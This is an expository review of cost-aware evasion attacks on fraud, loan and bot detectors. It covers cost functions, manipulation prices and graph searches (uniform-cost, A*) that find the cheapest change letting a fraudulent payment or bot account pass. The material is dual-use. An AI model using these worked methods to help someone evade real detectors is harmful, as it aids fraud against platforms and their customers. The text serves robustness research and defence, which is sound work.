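# Evading fraud and bot detectors when every manipulation has a cost: graph-based attacks on tabular and linked data

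## Fraud detectors, and what it means to evade one

Fraud detectors sort payments, accounts, reviews or loan applications into those that look honest and those that someone should block or check. Banks, shops and online platforms handle too many cases for people to read each one, so a statistical model scores every case and the company acts on the high scores. Fraudsters then have a reason to change their payments or accounts until the score falls. Researchers call such a change an evasion attack, and study how an attacker might find one, what it would cost and how a detector could withstand it.

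Most such models take tables as input. Each row is a case and each column is a feature. A feature can be a number, such as an amount; a position on a scale, such as a risk grade; or an unordered category, such as a type of device. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives a toy example in which a payment has two features, an amount of $200 and an Android phone. Its experiments use tables with more features, covering about 600,000 card transactions, 300,000 home-loan applicants, and 3,400 Twitter accounts belonging to people or bots.

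The model gives each row a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system classifies the row as fraud if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker whose payment scores 0.62 can evade the detector by lowering the score to 0.49. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) also covers attackers who want a score further below the threshold.

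The learned model is rarely the only check. According to *Grad* (2025), the Chinese internet company Tencent first checks every user against a blacklist and a set of fraud rules, and only those who trigger neither go on to the model. A fraudster therefore has to avoid the blacklist and the rules as well as fool the model.

### The models in use

Kireev and colleagues attacked three types of model. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Gradient-boosted decision trees add up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree is a short chain of questions (is the amount above $150? is the device a phone?), and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. TabNet is a neural network designed for tables.

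Trees and neural networks require different attacks. A neural network's score varies smoothly with its numeric inputs, so an attacker can compute the direction in which the score falls fastest. The standard attacks on image classifiers follow that direction. A tree's score stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. *FraudBench* (2026) notes that boosted trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM remain strong baselines and are common in practical risk modelling. A robustness test that covers only neural networks therefore misses an important part of what companies run.

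The ranking of these models has shifted. In mid-2025 the benchmark *TabArena* (2025) still found boosted trees to be strong contenders. Neural networks matched them when given enough tuning time, and "foundation models" did better on smaller datasets. A tabular foundation model trains in advance on many tables, then takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the unlabelled ones directly. By May 2026 Prior Labs, which develops one family of these models, reported that foundation models had displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium benchmarks. Its newest model, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features. The attack experiments of Kireev and colleagues predate that model by three years.

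Another family of detectors uses links between records. A graph neural network (GNN) scores a payment or an account by combining its own features with those of its neighbours, such as other payments on the same card. Detectors can also use links without a neural network. In *GADBench*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on ten datasets of linked records and found that tree ensembles could beat the latest specialised GNNs when each record's features included simple summaries of its neighbours. To find out what the links contribute, researchers compare a graph detector with its graph-free counterpart, the same kind of model trained only on each record's own features.

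### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is not very informative when fraud is rare. If two payments in a thousand are fraudulent, a detector that approves every payment is right 99.8% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures based on how the detector's scores rank the cases.

AUC is the probability that a random fraud scores above a random honest case. In a list of ten payments sorted from highest score to lowest, with the only frauds in first and fourth place, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one fraud and one honest payment. The first fraud outranks all eight honest payments and the second outranks six, so AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, against recall, the share of all fraud that is caught. It is usually estimated by averaging the precision at each fraud's place in the list. Here precision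 is 1/1 at the first place and 2/4 at the fourth, so the estimate is 0.75.

If each honest payment is replaced by a hundred, AUC stays at 0.875 because the share of fraud-honest pairs ranked correctly does not change. Precision at the second fraud drops to 2/202, and PR-AUC falls to about 0.50. An investigator working down the list would have to clear 200 honest payments between the first fraud and the second, which AUC does not reflect. For this reason, *robROSE* (2020), a paper on imbalanced fraud data, calls PR-AUC the more informative measure, as does *FraudBench*.

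McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rarity is the reason. They prove that AUC weights all ranking mistakes equally, whereas PR-AUC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. In the example of ten payments, an attack that pushes either fraud down one place lowers AUC to 13/16. PR-AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.50 if the top fraud slips to second place, but only to 0.70 if the other slips from fourth to fifth. PR-AUC therefore suits a team that can check only the top of the list, even if fraud is common. It is a poor guide to frauds that already score low, because a fraud that an attack has moved to the middle of a long list could fall to the bottom with hardly any effect on PR-AUC. McDermott and colleagues also show that selecting models by PR-AUC can favour groups in which positive cases are more frequent,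 at the expense of other groups.

AUC is useful for studying attacks because it is a count of pairs. If an attack can lower a fraud's score by at most d and leaves honest scores unchanged, AUC can fall by no more than the share of pairs in which the fraud's score is higher by d or less. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) uses this to bound the damage from undiscovered attacks.

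Rarity does affect AUC by leaving a model fewer frauds to learn from. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, a foundation model, with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, while making loan defaults scarcer. TabPFN-3's lead in AUC grew from about 0.012 to about 0.035. At the lowest default rate, 0.25%, TabPFN-3 kept about 92% of its original AUC and CatBoost kept 88.7%. All of these figures come from data in which nobody was trying to evade the model.

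### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks on machine learning by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. For example, an attacker might slip fraudulent payments labelled "honest" into the training data, which makes the resulting model faulty. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input so that the model gives the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Kireev and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original input correctly, because a fraud that the detector would have missed anyway needs no attack.

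Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the score or only the decision. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of which features the model uses but not of its weights. White-box access is unrealistic for most outsiders, but NIST justifies assuming it as a test against the worst case. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on tabular models, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 gray-box.

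"Black-box" attackers can differ widely in what they learn from the detector. Kireev and colleagues assume an attacker who can query arbitrary examples and read the exact score, which shows whether a change helped even when the decision stays the same. An attacker who learns only whether a payment went through has much less information, so a success rate measured with access to scores doesn't carry over to that setting.

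### Why a small distance is the wrong limit

Any definition of an attack has to limit what the attacker can change, since an attacker with no limits could submit an honest payment instead. NIST traces the earliest studies of such attacks to work on spam filters in 2004, and the earliest theory to 1988. Kireev and colleagues note that in early formal treatments, the attacker looked for the lowest-cost input that would evade the detector. After researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, most of the field began measuring changes by their distance from the original input instead of their cost.

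The distance is usually an Lp norm, which raises the size of each feature's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L0 counts the features that changed, and L∞ is the largest single change. The attacker may use any input within a small distance ε of the original. This rule makes sense for images because every number is a pixel's brightness on the same scale, and a person can't see a small enough total change.

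Applying the rule to the $200 payment from an Android phone requires measuring distance, so the analyst must first convert the device type to numbers. The common method gives each type its own column, with a 1 for the type in use and a 0 for the others. Amounts can stay in dollars, or the analyst can first divide them by, say, 10,000 to bring the columns to a similar scale.

| Change to the payment | L2 distance, amounts in dollars | L2 distance, amounts divided by 10,000 |
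|---|---|---|
| $200 becomes $201 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Android becomes iPhone | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $200 becomes $2,000 | 1,800 | 0.18 |

When amounts are measured in dollars, switching phones counts as a slightly bigger change than adding one dollar, and the jump to $2,000 counts as an enormous one. After rescaling, switching phones is by far the biggest change of the three. The ranking changes only because the analyst chose different units for the same payments.

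It is also unclear what "imperceptible" would mean here. A person looking at an image might notice something odd, but a payment database records $200 and $201 as different amounts, and no one can say at which dollar the difference becomes visible. A change from an Android phone to an iPhone can't be made in small steps at all. Kireev and colleagues argue that even an agreed definition might be beside the point. Raising a payment from $200 to $201 gains the fraudster a dollar, and whether the fraudster switches devices depends on what switching costs. Raising the payment to $2,000 is an obvious change, but if it gets through, it brings in ten times as much. Withstanding every "small" change doesn't show that a detector would catch this one.

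A limit on distance also allows changes it should exclude. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, which is the smallest possible L0 distance, but the applicant is now a worse risk and a refusal would be correct. This fails the requirement in image research that an adversarial example keep its true label. Kireev and colleagues drop that requirement for tabular data. They count a change as a real threat if the attacker can produce the changed record in practice, afford it and get the desired decision, even if the true label changes. This is persuasive for stolen cards, because a payment is still fraudulent if the thief switches phones. It is less persuasive for loans, because an applicant who becomes creditworthy in order to pass has arguably not deceived anyone.

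Some researchers have kept imperceptibility as a goal and tried to adapt it to tables. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet et al., 2019) introduced the first general attack on tables, which allows larger changes to less important features than to important ones. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on, among other things, how many features they change, how far the result lies from the original and whether they touch sensitive features. These measures may help predict what a human reviewer would notice, but they don't show what an attack costs the attacker, because a feature can matter little to the prediction and still be very hard to change.

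Researchers have been slow to act on the criticism. Of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 used Lp norms as an attack objective, which the reviewers attribute to the ease of borrowing image methods and the lack of a standard alternative. If cost replaces distance, someone must still use knowledge of the domain to choose the limit, but a fraud department can at least debate a limit set in money.

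A vector near the original may also describe an impossible object, such as one whose total debt differs from the sum of its parts. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the real objects those vectors represent. The mapping from objects to vectors often has no inverse, so an attacker who finds a vector that evades the detector may still be unable to make a matching object.

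### Two kinds of graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. In research on evading fraud detectors, the word refers to two different things.

The nodes in a record graph are real records. If payments A and B use the same card, and payments B and C go to the same merchant, the graph has three nodes and two edges, one for the relation "same card" and one for "same merchant". Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim study graphs that connect reviews with a shared user or product, or accounts with a shared device. GNNs take such a graph as input, and an attacker can try to influence the score by adding or removing edges.

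In a transformation graph, every node is a version of the same record. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a toy bot detector that uses only an account's age in days and its number of replies. An account that is 10 days old with 4 replies has up to four neighbours: the same account at 11 or 9 days old, or with 5 or 3 replies. Each edge represents one change and has a cost. If every edge costs 1, reaching the version that is 13 days old with 4 replies costs 3. The attacker wants the lowest-cost path to any version that the detector classifies as human.

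The three payments in the record graph all exist at once. The transformation graph shows the attacker's options. Only its starting account exists, and the attacker will create at most one of the many others. The detector never receives this graph, which can be drawn even for a detector that uses no links.

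## What a manipulation costs, and how anyone knows

In the toy transformation graph for bot accounts, every change costs 1, but real changes differ in cost. A like costs much less than a well-written reply, and an attacker can make an existing account older only by waiting. The cost of evading a detector depends on these individual costs, and researchers have had to guess most of them.

### From spam filters to payments

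*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats evasion as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, and the cost of the altered message is the sum of these. An infinite cost marks a change the spammer can't make. The spammer leaves the message alone if the cheapest way to evade the filter costs more than it would bring in.

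Dalvi and colleagues invented the costs used in their tests. Adding a word cost 1 unit in one test, adding a character cost 0.1 in another, and replacing a word with a synonym cost 1 in a third. Getting a message through was worth 20 units, so the spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters or substitute up to 20 synonyms before the cost exceeded the gain. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words at a fixed cost per word, 477 when the cost was per added character, and 408 when the spammer used synonyms. A filter designed to account for the spammer's best move missed 93, 94 and 164 in the same three tests.

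However, that second filter used the spammer's exact costs. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such exact knowledge was unlikely in practice, but they thought each side could roughly guess the other's costs.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the filter works, but still assumed that the attacker knows what each change costs. They started from the message b that the spammer would most like to send, and defined the cost of sending x instead as

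cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit. This price need not be in cash. Lowd and Meek expected the product's name to be expensive to remove from a sales e-mail because the e-mail would sell less without it. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through.

The price of changing each feature affects which one an attacker should target. Against a linear classifier with numeric features, the cheapest attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. Suppose that moving one feature by a unit lowers the fraud score by 3 and costs $6, while moving another by a unit lowers it by 1 and costs $0.50. The first feature matters more to the model, but each dollar spent on it lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 2 for the second. A defender who protected only the first feature would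 leave the cheaper attack open.

If every aᵢ equals 1, Lowd and Meek's formula becomes the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The distances that became dominant after 2013 can therefore be read as unusual cost functions, in which a unit of change costs the same for every feature and an increase costs as much as a decrease. In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues returned to explicit costs by assigning dollar amounts to the edges of a transformation graph. In 2023, Kireev and colleagues replaced the limit on distance with a limit on cost.

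Kireev and colleagues fix a budget ε and look for any attack within it, whereas earlier work looked for the attack with the lowest cost. The two problems are closely related, since an attack within the budget exists exactly when the minimal adversarial cost is at most ε.

### What a cost function contains

A cost function c(x, x′) gives the cost of turning record x into record x′. Kireev and colleagues require only that it be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, it can be asymmetric. For example, Kulynych and colleagues let their attacker add tweets at a cost but not delete old ones. If nobody can change a feature, an analyst can assign an infinite cost to changing it or leave every version that changes it out of the feasible set, which contains the versions of the record that the attacker could really produce.

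Most of this research also assumes modular costs, which means that the total is the sum of a separate price for each changed feature:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

In the conference talk on their paper, Kireev and colleagues illustrated this with a fraudulent $267 payment. The attacker can change three of its features.

| Feature | Original | Changed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card type | Visa | Mastercard | $20 |
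| Recipient's e-mail domain | epfl.ch | gmail.com | $0.50 |
| Billing country | Italy | UK | $14 |

All three changes together cost $34.50. A count of changed features would treat the new card and the new e-mail address as equal, although the card costs 40 times as much. In the talk's example, changing the e-mail address alone makes the detector approve the payment, so the minimal adversarial cost of this payment is at most $0.50.

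Dalvi and colleagues added a condition that a direct change never costs more than a detour, because an attacker could always take the detour. If moving the billing country from Italy to Ireland costs $3 and from Ireland to the UK costs $4, then moving it directly from Italy to the UK can cost at most $7. A transformation graph meets this condition automatically, because the cost of reaching a version is the cost of the cheapest path to it.

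Changes to links need their own costs. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim give each relation, such as "same card" or "same user", one cost for injecting a link and another for deleting one. These can differ widely. For example, anyone can create a link to other reviews of a popular product by reviewing it, but a fraudster whose job is to promote that product can't easily avoid the link. An attack's total cost is the number of injections times the injection cost plus the number of deletions times the deletion cost, summed over all relations. Deletions are also capped, because the attacker can delete only links to accomplices.

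### The prices researchers have assumed

Kulynych and colleagues based their bot prices on what online services charged at the time, which was about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. Their attacker could only increase these four features. The detector sorted each numeric feature into buckets and ignored differences within a bucket, so the researchers counted only the cost of reaching the lower edge of the new bucket. If an account has 12 tweets and the next bucket starts at 20, the move costs 8 × $2 = $16.

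At these prices, the attacker could get 70% of the flagged test accounts past the detector. The minimal adversarial cost for those accounts ranged from $0.02 to $281.60 and averaged $35.70. No permitted combination of changes worked for the other 30%.

Some of these amounts are probably too low. Two of the four features are averages, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet, and the method as described multiplies the price by the change in the feature. By that calculation, raising the average by one like costs $0.025, but an account with 100 tweets would need 100 more likes, which cost $2.50.

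Kireev and colleagues used the same four prices for bots five years later, and drew up new lists for card payments and home loans.

| Data | Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Device type | $0.10 |
| Card payments | E-mail domain | $0.20 |
| Card payments | Card type | $20 |
| Home loans | Weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 each |
| Home loans | Income | $1 per extra $1 |
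| Home loans | Phone details | $10 each |
| Home loans | Car or home ownership, occupation, address matches | $100 each |
| Home loans | Education, family status, children | $1,000 each |
| Home loans | Outside credit score | $10,000 per halving of the gap to the top score |

The card prices differ a little from those in the talk, and the paper has no price for billing country. Kireev and colleagues call all of these lists hypothetical scenarios. They based the prices for a new card and a new phone number on illicit prices when they wrote the paper, but chose the $1,000 and $10,000 figures as examples.

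The credit-score price shows what a cost function can express that a distance can't. It models "piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit record shares credit with someone else for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each such arrangement moves a score x to the midpoint between x and 1. The gap to the top score halves each time, so after n arrangements it is (1 − x)/2ⁿ. Reaching a score of x′ therefore takes

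n = log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′))

arrangements at $10,000 each. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the second rise is only a fifth as large. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 shrinks the gap tenfold, which takes about 3.3 arrangements and costs about $33,000. A perfect score is out of reach at any price. Kireev and colleagues don't present this as fully realistic, since they can't know how the agencies compute their scores.

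Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim express costs as relative difficulties rather than dollar amounts. Only the ratio of cost to budget matters, so multiplying every cost and the budget by ten leaves the attacker with the same options. For a dataset of Yelp reviews, they compare a scenario where fake identities are easy to obtain with one where the platform verifies identities.

| Two reviews share | To inject a link | To delete a link | Cheap identities (inject / delete) | Verified identities (inject / delete) |
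|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Post from an account with a history | Use a fresh account for each review | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| A product and month | Review the product that month | Shift the timing | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| A product and rating | Choose that rating | Choose a rating that hurts the campaign | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

If identities are cheap, a fraudster with a budget of 2 can delete up to four same-user links or inject one. If identities must be verified, deleting or injecting even one same-user link exceeds that budget. In both cases, the fraudster can inject two same-month links, but deleting even one exceeds the budget.

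Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim took none of these numbers from operational data, and describe them as scenarios rather than measurements. They also repeated their tests over wide ranges of costs and calculated a break-even cost for each relation, above which the relation would be safe to use. A platform then only needs to know whether a fake link costs more than the break-even figure, which is easier than working out its exact cost.

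### Where adding up prices goes wrong

Modular costs are convenient, but one action often changes several features at once. The loan data have six features that record whether an applicant's registered, home and work addresses match, three by region and three by city. Kireev and colleagues price each at $100 and, for simplicity, treat the features they allow to change as independent. Four of the six involve the registered address, so an applicant who changes that address could alter all four at once. The modular total would be $400, though the change might cost only $100.

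Reuse causes a similar problem. In the $267 example, a new card costs $20. If the fraudster uses that card for ten payments, it costs $2 per payment, and the three changes cost $16.50 instead of $34.50. The drawback for the fraudster is that reuse links the ten payments in the record graph, but a detector that scores each row separately does not use those links. Bulk discounts also lower the cost per record, and a price list for changing one record at a time omits them.

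An attacker can also replace one feature with a similar one. If a spammer replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", a filter with one feature per word registers two changes, one word removed and one added, although the spammer made only one. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) use a cost function that allows for such substitutions. Dalvi and colleagues avoided the double counting in their synonym test by making each position in the message a feature, so that a replacement counted once.

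The sum can also be too low. Posting more tweets lowers a bot account's average number of likes per tweet, so an attacker who wants to raise both features has to pay for extra likes. But bundles, reuse and bulk discounts make the sum too high, which is the more dangerous error for a defender.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim partly fix this for links. In some of their tests on reviews, moving a review to a different account has a cost, and the researchers then rebuild every link that the change affects. In others, a gang of fraudsters shares one budget. These tests led to the same broad conclusions as giving each link its own cost, though the costs were still assumptions.

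### Prices that someone has measured

Researchers have started to directly measure the price of verifying a fake account by text message. Many platforms require new users to enter a code sent to their phone, so people who create fake accounts pay for access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of such a verification across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge runs the index, and the published analysis covers twelve months of its data.

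The Jerusalem Post reported that a verification typically costs less than 30 US cents, and quoted Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calling the costs "absolutely trivial". *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) put the lowest prices at 8 cents. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* listed averages of 8 to 12 cents for several large platforms, and higher prices for messaging services that show a user's phone number to others.

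The undated methodology page of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives a higher typical price of about 50 cents. It adds that prices vary widely with the platform, the country and current demand. According to Bluewin, they also rise before national elections. A platform using these data should therefore look at the lowest price for its own accounts over a long period, since a typical price across all platforms could be several times too high.

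These measurements make the "cheap identities" scenario more believable for new accounts. They don't confirm its numbers, because a newly verified account has no age, followers or history, and the index doesn't include prices for those. The index also doesn't cover payment cards or billing addresses, so the prices in the $267 example remain assumptions.

The same methodology page cites a report on social media manipulation in 2022 and 2023 from a NATO-affiliated research centre, which found that €10 bought either 10,000 likes or 200 comments, or a tenth of a cent per like and 5 cents per comment. If euros and dollars are treated as roughly equal, the like is 25 times cheaper than in the price list of Kulynych and colleagues, and the comment is 40 times cheaper than their tweet or reply. The comparison is loose because a bulk comment may be much cruder than a reply written to order. Even so,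 the 2018 prices, which Kireev and colleagues were still using in 2023, were probably far too high for an attacker working in bulk.

AI may have widened the gap. The $2 in the 2018 list paid for a person to write a tweet, which language models can now do. The verification index tracks access to phone numbers, not the cost of writing, so it can't be used to estimate how much this has lowered the cost of running a convincing bot.

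### Why a low estimate is the safe one

Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to know their own costs because they incur them. Defenders have to estimate those costs, but a lower bound is enough.

Suppose a better detector blocks the $267 payment unless the fraudster changes the card, the e-mail domain and the country together. These changes cost $34.50 at the listed prices, so the detector seems safe against anyone with a budget of $30. But if the card really costs $12, the total is $26.50, which that fraudster can afford. A defender who overestimates the price of a card therefore also overestimates the detector's robustness.

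Now suppose the defender assumes $12 and the card really costs $20. The defender will guard against an attack that nobody with $30 can afford, which may waste effort but doesn't let any fraud through. Raising a price can only remove attacks that were within the budget, so a detector that withstands every attack affordable at the assumed prices also withstands every attack affordable at higher ones.

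Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove this for links and derive a safety margin from it. A detector that withstands an attacker with a $30 budget when every price is halved also withstands one with a $60 budget at full prices. If the defender knows only a range for each price, it is enough to test the detector with every price at the bottom of its range.

The lower bound has to apply to the total, however, and correct individual prices don't guarantee that. In the reused-card example, $20 is the correct price of a card, but $34.50 is more than double the cost per payment. A defender who suspects reuse or bulk discounts should divide the price by the largest number of records that could plausibly share it.

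A market price isn't necessarily a lower bound on an attacker's cost either, because it includes the seller's profit. Attackers who can supply their own phone numbers or accounts may pay less.

The principle also does not set the attacker's budget, so the defender still has to decide whether to plan for attackers with $30 or $3,000. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the defender must estimate this budget, the prices of manipulations, and how much a success is worth to the attacker.

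Assuming that every manipulation costs almost nothing would be safe, but it would weaken the detector. The attacker could then make any feasible change, and the detector could resist only by ignoring every feature an attacker can alter, including features that help it catch fraud. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found this with links: a defender who knew only a lower bound on costs never did better or worse than a detector without links. Accurate cost estimates are therefore useful because they show which inputs a detector can safely keep.

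## Searching a graph of possible changes for a cheap evasion

An attacker who knows the cost of every change still has to find a low-cost combination that evades the detector. Three features that can each change once give only eight combinations. The bot detector that Kulynych and colleagues attacked uses eleven numeric features, each sorted into up to 20 buckets, and records which of six apps an account has used. That allows up to 20¹¹ × 2⁶ versions of one account, or about 13 quadrillion. A computer checking a million versions a second would need about 400 years to try them all.

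Kulynych and colleagues treated the attack as a search for the cheapest path through a graph. Each node is a version of the account, and each edge is a change with a cost, so the algorithms that find the cheapest route on a map can also find the cheapest evasion.

### Building the graph

The transformation graph starts with one node, the current record. The analyst decides which single changes to allow. For the bot detector, an account could move up or down one bucket in any numeric feature, or start or stop using one app. Each change leads to a new node with its own possible changes, so any combination of changes is a path through the graph.

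If the attacker can't make a change, such as deleting tweets, the graph has no edge for it, so no search can return an account that requires that change. The graph doesn't depend on the detector, so an analyst can use the same graph to test any model.

In the main experiments, the attacker could change every feature, and every change cost the same. The detector reads each bucket as a separate column containing 0 or 1, so moving to the next bucket switches one column off and another on. This is an L1 distance of 2, which Kulynych and colleagues used as the weight of every edge. Moving up four buckets therefore costs 8, although the L1 distance between the first and last versions is still 2. The number of changes is half the path cost, but it can't be calculated from that distance.

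Kireev and colleagues instead draw an edge between any two versions that differ in one feature, so a numeric feature can change to any value on a grid in one step. A coarse grid makes the search faster, but it can miss a cheaper evasion that lies between two grid points. Both teams generate a version's neighbours only when the search reaches that version, rather than storing the whole graph.

### Uniform-cost search

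The $267 payment from the earlier example shows how a search works. A new card costs $20, a new e-mail domain $0.50 and a new billing country $14. Suppose the detector is a logistic regression, whose weighted sum is the log-odds of fraud, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraud score. The threshold is a score of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of 0, so the attacker must bring the log-odds down to 0 or below.

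In this invented case, the payment starts with log-odds of +1.5, a score of 0.82. Changing the card lowers the log-odds by 1.0, changing the e-mail domain lowers them by 0.4, and changing the country lowers them by 0.9.

| Changes | Total cost | Log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +1.5 | Block |
| E-mail | $0.50 | +1.1 | Block |
| Country | $14 | +0.6 | Block |
| E-mail and country | $14.50 | +0.2 | Block |
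| Card | $20 | +0.5 | Block |
| Card and e-mail | $20.50 | +0.1 | Block |
| Card and country | $34 | −0.4 | Approve |
| All three | $34.50 | −0.8 | Approve |

Uniform-cost search keeps a queue of versions it has reached but not yet examined. At each step, it removes the version with the lowest total cost and checks whether that version evades the detector. If not, it adds the version's neighbours to the queue. Here it examines the versions in the order the table lists them and stops at "card and country", so the minimal adversarial cost is $34.

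After examining "e-mail and country", the search adds the version with all three changes to the queue. That version would evade the detector, but the search continues because a cheaper evasion may still be in the queue. It accepts a version only when that version reaches the front of the queue. By then every cheaper version has failed, so the accepted version is certain to be the cheapest evasion in the graph.

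The drawback is that the search has to examine every version that costs less than the answer. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with their two-feature toy bot, which has four possible changes at each step. They calculate that 30 steps could lead to 4³⁰ nodes, which would take 36 years to examine at a billionth of a second each. However, that figure counts sequences of changes, and many sequences lead to the same account. With two features and at most 30 changes, there are no more than 1,861 different accounts, so a search that skips those it has already examined would finish almost at once. The number of versions becomes unmanageable when there are many features, because each feature multiplies it.

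### A* and an estimate that is never too high

The A* algorithm, which dates from 1968, avoids much of this work. It ranks each version by its cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost of evading the detector.

Suppose the toy bot account, which is 10 days old and has 4 replies, has log-odds of +2.0. Each extra reply lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and each extra day by 0.2, and every change costs 1. No single change can lower the log-odds by more than 0.5, so the account needs at least four changes to pass as human. The same reasoning gives a minimum for each of its neighbours.

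| Version | Cost so far | Log-odds | Least remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more reply | 1 | +1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One day older | 1 | +1.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| One day younger | 1 | +2.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| One reply fewer | 1 | +2.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A* continues from the version with one more reply and keeps adding replies one at a time. It reaches a successful version with 8 replies after expanding only four versions of the account. (Expanding a version means generating its neighbours in the graph.) Uniform-cost search would first expand all 25 versions that are up to three changes away from the original.

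A* always finds the cheapest evasion if the estimate, called a heuristic, never exceeds the true remaining cost. Such a heuristic is called admissible. If the estimate is too high for a version on the cheapest path, A* might leave that version in the queue and return a more expensive evasion.

For a linear model with log-odds f(x) = w·x + b, Kulynych and colleagues use the distance from x to the decision boundary:

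h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

Here w is the vector of the model's weights, and ‖w‖*, the dual norm, is the most that f can change per unit of distance. If edges measure L1 distance, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which is 0.5 in the toy example. For L2 distance it is the ordinary length of w, and for L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights. For any version that evades the detector, h is zero.

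The estimate h never exceeds the true cost of reaching the boundary. A move of length d changes f by at most d × ‖w‖*, so the boundary is at least |f(x)|/‖w‖* away. A path through the graph can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so its cost is at least that distance. The formula ignores that real accounts move by whole buckets, but this can only make the true cost higher.

The same idea works for prices in dollars if the largest reduction per dollar replaces the largest weight. In the payment example, changing the e-mail domain gives the best rate, lowering the log-odds by 0.4 for $0.50, or 0.8 per dollar. The remaining cost at the start is therefore at least 1.5/0.8, or about $1.88. This bound is valid but far below the true cost of $34, because it assumes that the attacker can keep buying reductions at the e-mail domain's rate, when the domain can change only once. A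 better bound uses each change at most once, starting with the largest reduction per dollar, and allows a fraction of the last one. The e-mail domain, the country and a fifth of the card together lower the log-odds by the required 1.5 and cost $18.50. Kulynych and colleagues left designing a heuristic for their own dollar prices to future work and used uniform-cost search instead.

Models with curved boundaries have no such simple formula. Other methods can compute or bound the distance for some of them, but take much longer. Kulynych and colleagues also tried an approximation that treats the model as linear around the current version and uses its gradient in place of w. This can overestimate the distance, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion. When they tested it on a support vector machine with a curved boundary, every evasion it found was still the cheapest possible.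 A* expanded fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but computing the gradients took so long that the attack ran no faster.

### Trading certainty for speed

Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a number ε greater than 1. The search then gives priority to versions that look close to success, even if they were expensive to reach. It may miss the cheapest evasion, but the one it finds costs at most ε times as much.

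Suppose that ε is 5 and the search returns an evasion that costs $50. Some version on the cheapest path is still waiting in the queue at that point. Its priority is the cost so far plus five times an estimate of the remaining cost. Because that estimate is never too high, the priority can't exceed five times the minimal adversarial cost. The search would have taken that version first if its priority were below $50, so the minimal cost is at least $10. A fast search can therefore still give a defender a lower bound on the cost of evasion.

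### The Twitter-bot study

Kulynych and colleagues tested these methods on 1,289 Twitter accounts that had fewer than 1,000 followers and that people had labelled as bots or humans. They trained a logistic regression on 1,160 accounts and kept 129 for testing. The model classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65%. They then attacked the 41 test accounts that the model classified as bots.

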